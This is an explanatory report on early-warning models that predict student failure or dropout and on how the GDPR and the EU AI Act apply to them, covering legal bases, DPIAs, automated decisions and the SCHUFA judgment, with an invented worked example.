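# Predictive learning analytics under the GDPR and the EU AI Act: explanation and documentation duties in education

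## What is predictive learning analytics, and which laws apply to it?

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners in order to understand or improve their learning. Predictive learning analytics uses the same data to estimate how likely a particular student is to fail a course or drop out, so that somebody can step in early. The software that does this is called an early-warning model, and the probability it gives for one student is a risk score. In the European Union (EU), these tools are subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the student's data, and the AI Act, which covers the system.

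The Society for Learning Analytics Research dates its first definition of the field to 2011. That definition covered measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners and their contexts. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026) revised it for the society, adding interpretation and communication and requiring the result to offer "actionable insights" for learning and teaching. The paper places dashboards, early-alert systems and automated messages within the field, and studies that only compare the accuracy of predictive algorithms in the neighbouring field of educational data mining.

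The Norwegian Expert Group for learning analytics, which advised Norway's education ministry in 2023, set a stricter test, under which learning analytics has taken place only once the analysis has led to some change. A risk score that nobody acts on does not qualify. The GDPR has no such threshold, since computing the score already counts as processing personal data. The group also found that schools and universities rarely use the term "learning analytics", and neither EU law uses it at all. An institution can therefore have duties under both laws without calling its work learning analytics.

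### What institutions know, and how a model learns from it

Universities hold roughly four kinds of data that are useful for prediction: logs of visits, clicks and quiz attempts from online learning platforms such as Moodle or Canvas; records of submitted and missed assignments; grades; and background details such as age, earlier schooling and enrolment status. Some institutions track more than this. Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction* describes how Georgia State University in the United States monitors hundreds of risk indicators for every undergraduate, including late tuition payments.

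Academic records provide much of the predictive power. In its review of the literature, *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) lists course failure rates, grade trajectories, accumulated credits and time to progress as the variables that most consistently predict dropout. Platform activity data has the advantage of being available daily from the first week, when a new student has no university grades yet.

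Marcuccio and Tassinari (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to predict early school leaving in secondary education*, found that prediction is well established in universities but little studied in secondary schools, which generally lack the data infrastructure it needs. They also argue that a school may legitimately decide not to use prediction, because labelling a child as at risk can change how teachers treat that child.

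Building a model takes four steps:

1. The developer collects the records of past cohorts as they stood at a fixed point in the course, say week six, together with what happened to each student afterwards.
2. An algorithm finds the weights that best connect the early records to the outcomes.
3. The developer tests the result on past students whom the algorithm has not seen.
4. The institution runs the model on current students, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

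The Open University in the United Kingdom builds and validates its models on earlier runs of a module and then applies them to the current run, according to its *OU Analyse Dashboard*. This method assumes that the new cohort resembles the old ones. If a lecturer doubles the number of assignments, missing two of them no longer means the same thing as it did the year before.

The algorithms are mostly standard. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) lists regularised logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting as typical choices. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, so a single prediction is much harder to trace by hand.

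### An example model

The following early-warning model is an invention for illustration. No institution uses it, and its weights do not come from real data. It has three inputs:

- D, the number of days in the last 14 on which the student was active on the platform
- M, the number of missed assignments
- G, the student's school grade relative to the cohort average, so that −1 means one point below it

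The model first computes a sum, z, and then turns it into a probability:

z = −1.0 − 0.15D + 0.8M − 0.5G

probability of failing = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The university flags every student whose probability is above 0.6, which corresponds to a z above about 0.41.

A student who was active on four days, missed two assignments and had a school grade one point below average has z = −1.0 − 0.6 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.5. The probability of failing is 0.62, and the university flags the student. A classmate with ten active days, no missed assignments and an average school grade has z = −2.5 and a probability of about 0.08.

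The weights affect the odds of failing, which is the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. Each missed assignment multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Each extra active day multiplies them by about 0.86, and each additional grade point by about 0.61.

Had a developer trained the model on real students, the weights would be those that minimise the following sum over all past students:

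−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a student who failed and 0 for one who passed, and p is the model's predicted probability that the student would fail. The sum grows quickly when the model gives a high probability to the wrong outcome.

A score of 0.62 is an estimate for a group of students. If the model is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 past students with that score failed and the other 38 passed. Flagging all 100 would raise a false alarm for about 38 of them. The cut-off of 0.6 is also a choice, because the statistics do not determine where it should be. Lowering it to 0.5 would flag more of the students who are going to fail, but also more of those who are going to pass.

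The weights also do not identify causes. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* reports the criticism that a variable's importance in a model does not show where an intervention would work. The flagged student could log in on six more days without reading anything and get a lower risk score, but be just as likely to fail. Working out how much each input contributed to a score is easy when the model adds up three variables, but much harder for the larger models in use.

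### How a score reaches people

Purdue University in the United States piloted Course Signals, one of the first working systems, in 2007. According to *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), it combined grades, academic history, demographic data and platform activity into a red, yellow or green signal on the student's course page and prompted teachers to contact the student. Purdue reported fewer low grades and better retention. Critics then pointed out that students who stay longer at university also take more courses with the system, so a selection effect may explain some of the retention gain.

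Current systems deliver their output in several ways, and the method matters legally. The least intrusive is a dashboard that a tutor consults. At Georgia State, tens of thousands of alerts a year prompt advisers to call, email or text a student. Other systems send messages directly to students without going through staff.

A score could also determine a student's grade or place in a remedial group. Media and Learning's *Predicting grades early* describes a tool at Leiden University in the Netherlands that predicts final grades from online activity and comes within one grade point for roughly six students in ten. That may be accurate enough to prompt a conversation, but if the tool replaced an exam, it would misgrade roughly four students in ten by more than a point.

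OU Analyse, the Open University's system, is among the largest for which figures exist. According to an Open University evaluation, it predicts each week whether each student will submit the next tutor-marked assignment, and it gives tutors a list of students at risk with a justification for each prediction. By 2020, tutors on all undergraduate modules had access, and the system made predictions for more than 150,000 students a year. The tool is still current, as the Open University reports an award for it in 2025.

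Inside the EU, the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university in Spain, has gone further towards automation. UOC (2023) described a system that predicts dropout risk daily from students' characteristics, results and clicks, and automatically sends messages to high-risk students. To limit false alarms, it waits until a student has been in the risk category for a set number of consecutive days.

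The university tried the system with 581 first-semester students and also ran a pilot in a course of 1,500. It reported a 12% difference in dropout between participants and students who had declined. That comparison has the same weakness that critics found in Purdue's figures, because students who volunteer may already be more committed. The 5% improvement on the previous semester, when the university used an older version, is more believable.

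Susnjak and colleagues provide better evidence from a large university where a model estimates each student's probability of completing the qualification every day, and support staff use this estimate as one of the main inputs in deciding whom to contact. They matched 1,859 supported students with similar unsupported ones, using the model's scores and other variables. The supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, though the effect on how fast they finished was uncertain. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded factors such as motivation. Susnjak and colleagues also cite a rare large randomised trial from 2020, in which students with a 31–40% predicted chance of completing were more likely to stay if the university contacted them.

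Several European countries now have systems of this kind. *Optimierungspotentiale der Studienabbruchsvorhersage durch Frühwarnsysteme* (Pelz, Schulze-Stocker et al., 2024) reports early-warning systems at some German universities and examines the one at TU Dresden. In Italian schools, the national testing institute, INVALSI, uses an indicator of "fragility" to identify individual pupils at risk of failure. Latempa (2025) objects in *La schedatura degli studenti* that INVALSI does not publish the thresholds and that nobody outside the institute can check the classification. INVALSI defends early identification by comparing it to knowing one's medical risk factors.

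### The two laws

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, whatever technology the organisation uses. The flagged student's four active days, two missed assignments and school grade are personal data, and so is the resulting score of 0.62. Producing the score is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Stricter rules apply if the score leads to an automated decision, meaning one that no human takes and that has legal or similarly significant effects on the student.

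The AI Act, published in July 2024, resembles product safety law. Its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Certain education uses are on its list of high-risk systems, which must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban.

The Act is taking effect in stages. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the first bans took effect in February 2025 and most other rules in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 2026, postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, including education, to 2 December 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed amendments to the GDPR (here called the GDPR Omnibus proposal). A proposal has no legal force until the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member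 states' governments, adopt it.

The GDPR and the AI Act can apply separately or together. If an adviser worked out the example model's sum for one student on a pocket calculator and typed the result into the student's file, only the GDPR would apply. A vendor that put a finished product for predicting failure on sale could already have duties under the AI Act, even if it had no customers and was processing no student data. A university that uses such a product on its students has to comply with both laws, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights and duties in place.

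Both laws are EU regulations, so they bind directly in every member state without national implementing laws. The binding rules are in the numbered articles. The recitals, which precede the articles, give the legislature's reasons. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

Guidelines on these laws are not binding. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national data protection authorities, issues them for the GDPR, and the European Commission issues them for the AI Act. Kaliisa, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming but Uneven Storm*, class such documents as soft law. A university does not break a rule just by ignoring them, but it should expect the authority that investigates it to follow them.

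Supervisory authorities enforce the GDPR. They are independent public bodies, such as Italy's Garante and Spain's AEPD, that handle complaints, order changes and impose fines. National market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. Disputes can end up in court, and a national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. The Court's interpretation is binding and prevails over any guideline.

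### Who is who

Each law assigns roles to the organisations involved. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) reproduces the definition of provider, which covers public authorities and free systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use", so a university can be the provider of a tool it uses only internally.

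Supposing that the tool meets the Act's definition of an AI system, the roles usually fall out as follows.

| How the university gets the tool | Controller | Processor | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a product that the vendor hosts | University | Vendor | Vendor | University |
| Builds it and runs it on its own servers | University | None | University | University |
| Commissions it and runs it under its own name | University | Contractor, if it handles student data | University | University |

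A tutor who opens the dashboard acts for the university and holds none of these roles personally.

Roles can also shift after the contract is signed. A vendor that uses one university's student records to improve the product it sells to others is pursuing its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties towards the students. Universities can also become suppliers. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya built its system for its own courses and by 2023 was adapting it to another organisation's training platform. A university that supplies its tool to an outside body in the EU is a provider, and that body, as deployer, has to rely on the university for the system's documentation.

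## What must be settled and written down before student data are used for prediction?

Before an early-warning model scores any students, the controller (usually the university, or the body that runs the school) needs a purpose, a legal basis for that purpose, limits on the data it uses and keeps, a contract with any vendor, and an entry in its record of processing under the GDPR. Most early-warning models also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a university that made sound choices but did not document them can still be in breach.

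### Purpose, and the reuse of teaching data

Article 5 of the GDPR lets an institution collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". "Improving the student experience" is too vague, because almost any use would fit it. For the example model, a workable purpose would be to identify first-year students who may fail a particular course, so that a tutor can offer them help. The university would then need a separate justification to later pass the scores to a scholarship committee.

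Article 5 also forbids any later use that is incompatible with the original purpose. This matters because the platform recorded the student's four active days in order to deliver a course, and the admissions office collected the school grade in order to allocate places. Article 6(4) lists the factors to weigh:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context, including the relationship between the person and the institution
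- the sensitivity of the data
- the consequences for the person
- safeguards such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

Using student data to offer help within the same course is probably acceptable, since students expect a tutor to notice when they stop taking part. It is probably not acceptable to use three years of login records to rank applicants for a master's programme.

Training the model on past cohorts is harder to classify. Article 5 of the GDPR treats statistical uses as compatible with the original purpose if the institution applies safeguards, but recital 162 limits statistical uses to those whose results do not support measures or decisions about a particular person (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). An early-warning model is meant to support such measures. On a plain reading, then, the exception covers a study of why students fail but not the training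 of a model that will flag individual students.

Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, faced a similar problem when it reviewed a plan by NAV, Norway's welfare agency, to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.) Datatilsynet concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using AI to support its decisions, but was less sure that this basis covered training the model.

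### The legal basis

The controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). One of them, protecting somebody's vital interests, is irrelevant here. The other five compare as follows.

| Legal basis | Could a public university use it for an early-warning model? | What can the student do? |
|---|---|---|
| Public task | Yes, if the law gives it the task and the scoring is necessary for it | Object |
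| Legitimate interests | Not for its public tasks, though a private university might | Object |
| Consent | Rarely, because students depend on the university | Refuse, or withdraw at any time |
| Contract with the student | Only if it could not provide the course without scoring | Neither object nor withdraw |
| Legal obligation | Only if a law actually requires the processing | Neither object nor withdraw |

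Public task is usually the best legal basis for a public institution. The Norwegian Expert Group for learning analytics reached this conclusion in its main report, NOU 2023:19. Norwegian law obliges schools to adapt teaching to each pupil and to provide formative assessment (assessment that supports learning while it is under way), but schools decide how to do this and can do both without learning analytics. The group therefore rejected legal obligation as the basis. It also pointed out that pupils would lose their right to object under that basis.

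The same reasoning makes it harder to show that learning analytics is necessary for a public task. The group accepted that the data being useful is not enough, and cited a Court of Justice test of whether the institution could reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. It concluded that learning analytics can still qualify if its teaching value justifies the intrusion. The legal basis therefore depends partly on evidence. A university has a decent argument if its model finds failing students whom tutors would have missed, but a weak one if it has never checked whether the model does this.

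To rely on legitimate interests, the controller must weigh its own interest against those of the people whose data it processes. The regulation bars public authorities from using this basis when they perform their tasks (Fieldfisher, *Article 6 GDPR*). A private university may be able to use it, depending on whether national law treats it as a public authority.

A university probably cannot rely on its enrolment agreement as the legal basis for predicting students' results. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about Meta that processing based on a contract must be objectively indispensable to that contract, and a university can teach and examine students without predicting their results.

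The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Recital 43, controllers should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly where the controller is a public authority. A student who depends on an institution for grades, references and perhaps an extension may not feel able to refuse. The imbalance is greater for pupils in compulsory schooling, who cannot leave.

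Some researchers still want students to decide whether their data are used. Jones (2019), in *Learning analytics and higher education*, argues for informed consent, reasoning that privacy means control over information about oneself. An institution can instead rely on public task as its legal basis and still give students much of that control by letting them opt out without giving reasons, which goes further than the GDPR requires.

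### The right to object

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing, but only under some legal bases. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data* lists tasks in the public interest, official authority and legitimate interests. A student who objects has to give grounds relating to their particular situation.

The flagged student in the example might explain that they download all the readings on Mondays and study offline because their internet connection is poor, so four active days are a bad measure of their effort. The university would then have to stop scoring the student unless it could show compelling grounds that override the student's interests. activeMind.legal's *Recital 69* places the burden of proof on the university. That burden would be hard to meet, because the model's stated purpose is to help the student,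 and the student has declined the help. The software therefore needs a way to exclude individual students from scoring.

### What happens when a model depends on consent

Consent can also distort the data. In *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan, sampling equal numbers of men and women and oversampling ethnic minorities. The email asked one question, whether they would hypothetically agree to the use of their data for learning analytics. Only 272 students (6.8%) answered, and 197 of them (72.4%) agreed.

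More women than men answered (166 against 106), and White students answered at a higher rate than Black students (98 of 1,108, or 8.8%, against 28 of 684, or 4.1%). Among those who answered, consent did not differ significantly by gender or ethnicity, although the headline of the university's news item, *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021), gives a different impression. The study was too small to settle whether Black students consent at a different rate, since only 17 agreed and 11 refused.

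Half of the emails used opt-in wording, and 78.3% of those who answered them agreed, compared with 67.1% for opt-out wording. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.39 and treat the difference as negligible, but a standard test on their published counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the wording probably did matter.

The default rule has a much larger effect. Consent under the GDPR needs a clear affirmative act, so silence counts as a refusal. Under that rule, Michigan could have used the data of only 197 of 4,000 students, or about 5%. Under a legal basis that lets students object, it would have lost only the data of the 75 who refused and kept about 98%. A real request at enrolment would get more answers than a single email, but the gap between groups might well persist. A model trained on the 5% would mostly reflect students who answer the university's emails.

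A follow-up survey of 119 students gave some idea of why people refuse. Trust in the institution, concern about the amount of data collected and comfort with instructors' use of the data best explained their choices, and Black students reported less trust. Florian Schaub, one of the researchers, argued in the university's news item that institutions should still give students a choice but adjust their models for its effects.

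### Sensitive data and children

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin and religion, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. The example model's three inputs appear to fall outside these categories, but the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 can also cover data from which someone could deduce sensitive information.

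A two-week gap in a student's logins could mean illness, a job or a holiday, so it reveals little about health, whereas a count of extensions granted on medical grounds clearly reveals something. Frequent visits to a dyslexia support page and absences that fall on religious holidays are in between. Leaving such variables out avoids most of the legal difficulty but makes it harder for the university to check whether the model makes more mistakes about, say, disabled students.

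Children get extra protection, but parental consent is not always necessary. Article 8 of the GDPR requires it for online services offered directly to children under 16, an age that member states can lower to 13. The article applies only where consent is the legal basis, so a state school that relies on public task does not need parental consent. The law that sets out the task should be clear, however. The Norwegian expert group found that Norway's rule on adapting teaching did not let pupils predict which of their data a school would process, or how. It considered clarity especially important for children because they are vulnerable.

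### Limiting, correcting and deleting the data

Data minimisation means using only the data that are necessary for the purpose. A developer can test whether each variable is necessary by training the model with and without it and comparing the results. If the school grade G barely improved predictions, the university would have no good reason to include it. Data minimisation also applies to the level of detail. The example model needs a count of active days, so the university can record whether a student was active each day and discard the times and pages.

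The accuracy principle covers the inputs as well as the score. Suppose the flagged student had an extension for one of the two missed assignments, but nobody entered it in the platform. The correct value of M is then 1, z falls from 0.5 to −0.3, and the probability of failing falls from 0.62 to 0.43. The university would have flagged the student because of a clerical error. One pupil asked the Norwegian expert group what would happen if the pupil's mother used the computer halfway through an assignment. The platform records activity by account, so its data cannot reliably show who was using the computer.

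If a student with a risk score of 0.62 passes, a file that describes the student as "failing" would be inaccurate, but the pass does not show that the score was.

The university has to set a retention period for each kind of data. It can delete the example model's daily activity records after 14 days, unless it needs them for teaching. It can delete the scores once the course is over and any complaints are settled. Past cohorts' records are harder to decide on, because the university needs them to retrain the model. Pseudonymising them reduces the risk, but they remain personal data and still need an end date. The university can keep the example model's four weights, since nobody could work out anything about an individual student from four numbers.

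### The vendor contract and the record

If a vendor hosts the model, Article 28 requires a written contract. The contract must state the purpose and duration of the processing and the types of data, and it must limit the vendor to acting on the university's documented instructions. It must also require the vendor to keep the data secure, get permission before using subcontractors, help with students' requests and the DPIA, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

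The university should negotiate the terms for product improvement with particular care. An instruction to "provide and improve the service" is too loose if the vendor wants to retrain its model on one university's records and sell the result to others. The university should either prohibit that use or justify disclosing the data for it. Free tools need equal care, and the Norwegian expert group recommended the same data protection requirements for free and licensed resources in schools.

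Article 30 of the GDPR requires a record of processing. For the example model, the record would list the university and its data protection officer, the purpose, the students and data concerned, the recipients (tutors and the vendor), any transfer of data outside the European Economic Area, the deletion periods and the security measures. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are partly exempt, but not for regular processing such as a weekly score.

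### When a DPIA is mandatory

Article 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal title, requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. Three kinds of processing always need one. Large-scale monitoring of public areas is rarely relevant to student prediction, but the other two can be:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
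- large-scale processing of special categories of data or data about criminal convictions

The rule on evaluation does not include the word "solely", so it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Each national authority must also publish a list of processing that needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Norway's list includes evaluating learning, mastery and well-being at every level of education. Under the EU authorities' joint guidelines, processing usually needs a DPIA if it meets two of nine criteria, which include scoring people and systematic monitoring. The example model meets both of these, so the university should write a DPIA even if a flag leads only to a phone call.

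The DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures to address those risks. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of students or their representatives. Some deployers must also carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act.

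### A DPIA for the example model

The description is short. From week six, the university uses active days, missed assignments and school grade to compute a weekly score for every first-year student on the course. The vendor hosts the model. Tutors see the students with scores above 0.6 and call them. The university deletes the scores after the course.

To assess necessity, the university should compare the model with a simpler rule, such as calling every student who has missed two assignments. This rule would miss a student with one missed assignment, no active days and a school grade two points below average, whose probability of failing is 0.69 under the model. It would also trigger a call to a student with two missed assignments, twelve active days and a grade one point above average, whose probability is only 0.15. If results for past cohorts showed that the simple rule found the failing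 students just as well, the university could not justify processing data on active days and school grades.

The main risks and measures could look like this.

| Risk | How it could arise | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm follows the student | About 38 of every 100 students with a score of 0.62 would pass anyway | Show the flag only to the course tutor, and delete it after the course |
| Wrong data | An unrecorded extension raises the score from 0.43 to 0.62 | Import extensions before each run, and let students correct their data |
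| Unequal errors | Students who work offline or share a computer show fewer active days | Compare error rates between groups before launch, and drop D if the gap is large |
| Pressure to look busy | Students log in only to be counted | Store one yes or no per day, and tell tutors not to use D as a measure of effort |
| Support turns into selection | A department uses the flag to refuse students a work placement | Block access for staff outside tutoring, and log who opens the scores |

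If high risks remain after these measures, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the university to consult the supervisory authority before processing starts. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend this by six weeks. The university must also review the DPIA when the risk changes, for instance when a lecturer changes the number of assignments.

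### What Norway tried

Datatilsynet runs a regulatory sandbox where it works with the developers of selected AI projects on their legal problems. One of the first four projects was AVT, a Norwegian abbreviation for "activity data for assessment and adaptation" (SLATE, *AVT project selected for Datatilsynet's Responsible AI sandbox*, 2021). SLATE, a learning research centre at the University of Bergen, worked on AVT with the City of Oslo's education agency and KS, the association of Norwegian local authorities.

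AVT aimed to show pupils' progress and recommend learning resources, so it was not an early-warning model, but it used similar activity data. The question, according to Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects*, was how schools could use learning analytics for individual assessment and adapted teaching while protecting pupils' privacy. The report appeared in March 2022. The expert group's summary lists six concerns from it:

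- a chilling effect, in which pupils change their behaviour because they know that software records it
- inaccurate information
- unwanted stress
- special categories of data that need their own legal basis
- information about third parties
- decision support that turns into decision-making

Sandbox conclusions are advice and do not bind anyone, including Datatilsynet. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) examines the tension between Datatilsynet's roles as adviser and regulator.

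The expert group had a wider brief, covering schools, vocational colleges and universities. The Norwegian Government's *Introduction and summary of recommendations* lists the group's four recommendations: a clearer legal basis, a data protection code of conduct for schools, a framework for good practice in schools, and national guidelines for higher and vocational education. The proposed legal text would allow institutions to process personal data by "machine analysis and alignment" where this is ethically and pedagogically sound and necessary for their statutory tasks. The group avoided the term "learning analytics" in the text because pupils did not know it. The provision would only clarify how existing legal bases apply and would not itself be one.

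The group also wanted a national body to prepare DPIAs and processor agreements for tools that many schools use, although each school owner would remain responsible. Inspections the following year supported this idea. Datatilsynet (2024) inspected 50 municipalities by letter and found that heads or individual teachers often chose digital learning tools without any central assessment. Its director, Line Coll, said that hundreds of tools had not been assessed well enough. According to *Funn fra tilsyn med personvernet i skolen* (Datatilsynet, 2024), 28 municipalities wanted a central support service for these assessments, and more than 20 asked for guidance, examples and templates.

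### Do the rules block useful support or prevent surveillance?

The argument against the rules is that students can lose help because institutions are afraid of breaking the law. *The Expert Group's recommendations and proposals* reports that uncertainty about the legal basis has led Norwegian universities and their service providers to restrict access to analytics functions. The group stressed that doing nothing also has risks. If early contact keeps some students enrolled, as the randomised trial that Susnjak and colleagues cite suggests, then leaving a model unused harms some of the students who were likely to drop out.

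In *Mining for Knowledge, Not Trouble*, Ismayilzada, Karimov and Saarela (2025) review the literature and examples from universities, schools and colleges. They argue that consent is difficult to collect at scale, withdrawals and deletion requests leave gaps in the data, minimisation makes models less accurate, and smaller institutions avoid analytics because compliance is expensive. They do not measure any of these effects. They also treat consent as a requirement, but several of the problems shrink or disappear if the institution relies on public task as its legal basis, under which the right to deletion is also narrower.

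Students' views on being watched are the first reason to fix a purpose and limit the data. One pupil told the Norwegian group, "It's a form of stalking, since they know exactly what I'm doing". Others were glad that teachers could see their mistakes and help. In *A decade later* (2026), 369 participants watched videos of three analytics systems and viewed the predictive one less favourably than those that described their learning or recommended next steps. They were also generally unwilling to share personal data, especially for emotion detection and gaze tracking. Without a fixed purpose and a limit on data, an institution could add emotion and gaze data to an early-warning model whenever they improved its predictions.

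The Norwegian inspection also suggests that the rules often prevent nothing, since many schools adopted tools without assessing them. Much of the burden there came from each municipality doing the legal work alone. The GDPR does not require this, because Article 35 allows a single assessment to cover similar processing operations with similar risks. Even with shared assessments, a university that deletes old records and leaves out sensitive variables will sometimes have a less accurate model and miss some students whom a more intrusive one would have found.

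## When does a risk score count as an automated decision under the GDPR?

A risk score counts as an automated decision when it determines an important outcome for the student and no person has a real say in it. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. It normally does not cover an early-warning model that helps tutors choose whom to call, but it does cover one that removes flagged students from a course. Uses between these two are harder to classify, especially since the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit score could itself be an automated decision.

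### The three conditions

Article 22(1) protects people from any "decision based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, although the article is worded as a right. A university can therefore break it even if no student invokes the right or complains.

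The first requirement is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71 says a decision may include a "measure", so it need not be formal. Taking a student off a seminar list is a decision even if nobody sends a letter.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. The software need not be sophisticated, so a script that removes anyone with three missed assignments is as automated as a neural network. Staff chose the example model's inputs and set its cut-off at 0.6, but this does not make the decision any less automated, because none of them was deciding about a particular student.

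Finally, the decision must have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Legal effects change a person's rights or status, as when a university ends an enrolment or a public body withdraws a grant. The main guidance on "similarly significant" effects is WP251, a set of joint guidelines by the national data protection authorities, last revised in February 2018. Its criteria are whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Its examples include decisions that affect access to education, such as university admissions.

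If any of the three conditions is not met, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR does. Scoring the student is still profiling and needs a legal basis. If all three conditions are met, the university needs one of the exceptions and must also tell students about the logic involved.

### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(2) has three exceptions, none of which fits an ordinary university well.

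The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The authorities read "necessary" strictly and expect the controller to consider less intrusive methods. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without software. A private university with as many applicants might make the same argument. Automatic removal from a course of 300 students would be much harder to defend, since the example model flags perhaps 40 of them and staff could read 40 files in a day or two.

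A decision is also allowed if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 refers to express authorisation, so a general statutory duty to teach and support students is unlikely to be enough for a public university to automate a serious decision, even though that duty may be enough for the public task basis.

The remaining exception is explicit consent, which requires an express statement from the student. The imbalance of power between student and institution already makes it hard to show that consent is freely given, and the problem is greater here because more is at stake. A university could give students a real choice by offering each of them a decision by a person instead, without delay or penalty.

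Under the contract and consent exceptions, the university must at least let the student obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under the legal exception, the law that authorises the decision must provide the safeguards. If software removed the flagged student from a course because of the unrecorded extension described earlier, the student should be able to point this out to someone who can correct the record and restore the place. A reviewer who can only rerun the model on the same data does not provide this safeguard.

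Even where an exception applies, Article 22(4) allows an automated decision to rest on special categories of data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. Adding a count of medical extensions to the example model would therefore make an automated decision much harder to justify.

### Children

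Recital 71 says that an automated decision with serious effects "should not concern a child". Article 22 does not mention children, and a recital cannot add a prohibition to it, so the authorities' guidelines reject an absolute ban. They recommend that controllers generally not rely on Article 22's three exceptions to make such decisions about children, but allow them where necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare.

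A school might argue that an early-warning model falls within that reservation because its purpose is to help pupils. The argument is stronger for offering help than for moving a pupil to a lower set. But an offer of help will rarely have significant effects, so the school would seldom need the argument in that case. The recital may also matter to universities, because some first-year students are 17.

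### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit information agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. In Case C-634/21, which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

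The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The Court examined the same three conditions. Relying on recital 71, it read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. It held that producing the score was plainly profiling, and thus automated processing. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the Court concluded that the score had at least a similarly significant effect on the applicant.

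The Court then reasoned that if only the lender's refusal were a decision, as SCHUFA argued, the agency would not owe applicants the special information required for automated decisions. The lender would owe that information but generally could not provide it, because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score. Companies could also get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

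The Court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces such a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception. The Court did not define "strongly". Reliance in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but the judgment leaves open whether reliance in 80% of cases would be.

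### Does SCHUFA apply to student scores?

Whether a risk score counts as an automated decision depends partly on who produces it. The closest parallel to SCHUFA is an outside body that, as a controller, scores students for its own purposes and passes the results to institutions that act on them. For example, a company might sell universities a "probability of completing the degree" for each applicant. If admissions offices routinely rejected applicants with low scores, the company would be in almost exactly SCHUFA's position and would need an exception for producing the scores, in addition to whatever the universities needed for using them.

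A national body that sends schools a risk indicator, as Italy's INVALSI does, also resembles SCHUFA in structure. The comparison is weaker for the effect on pupils, which depends on how schools use the indicator. If a school uses it to offer extra lessons, the effect is very different from that of a refused loan.

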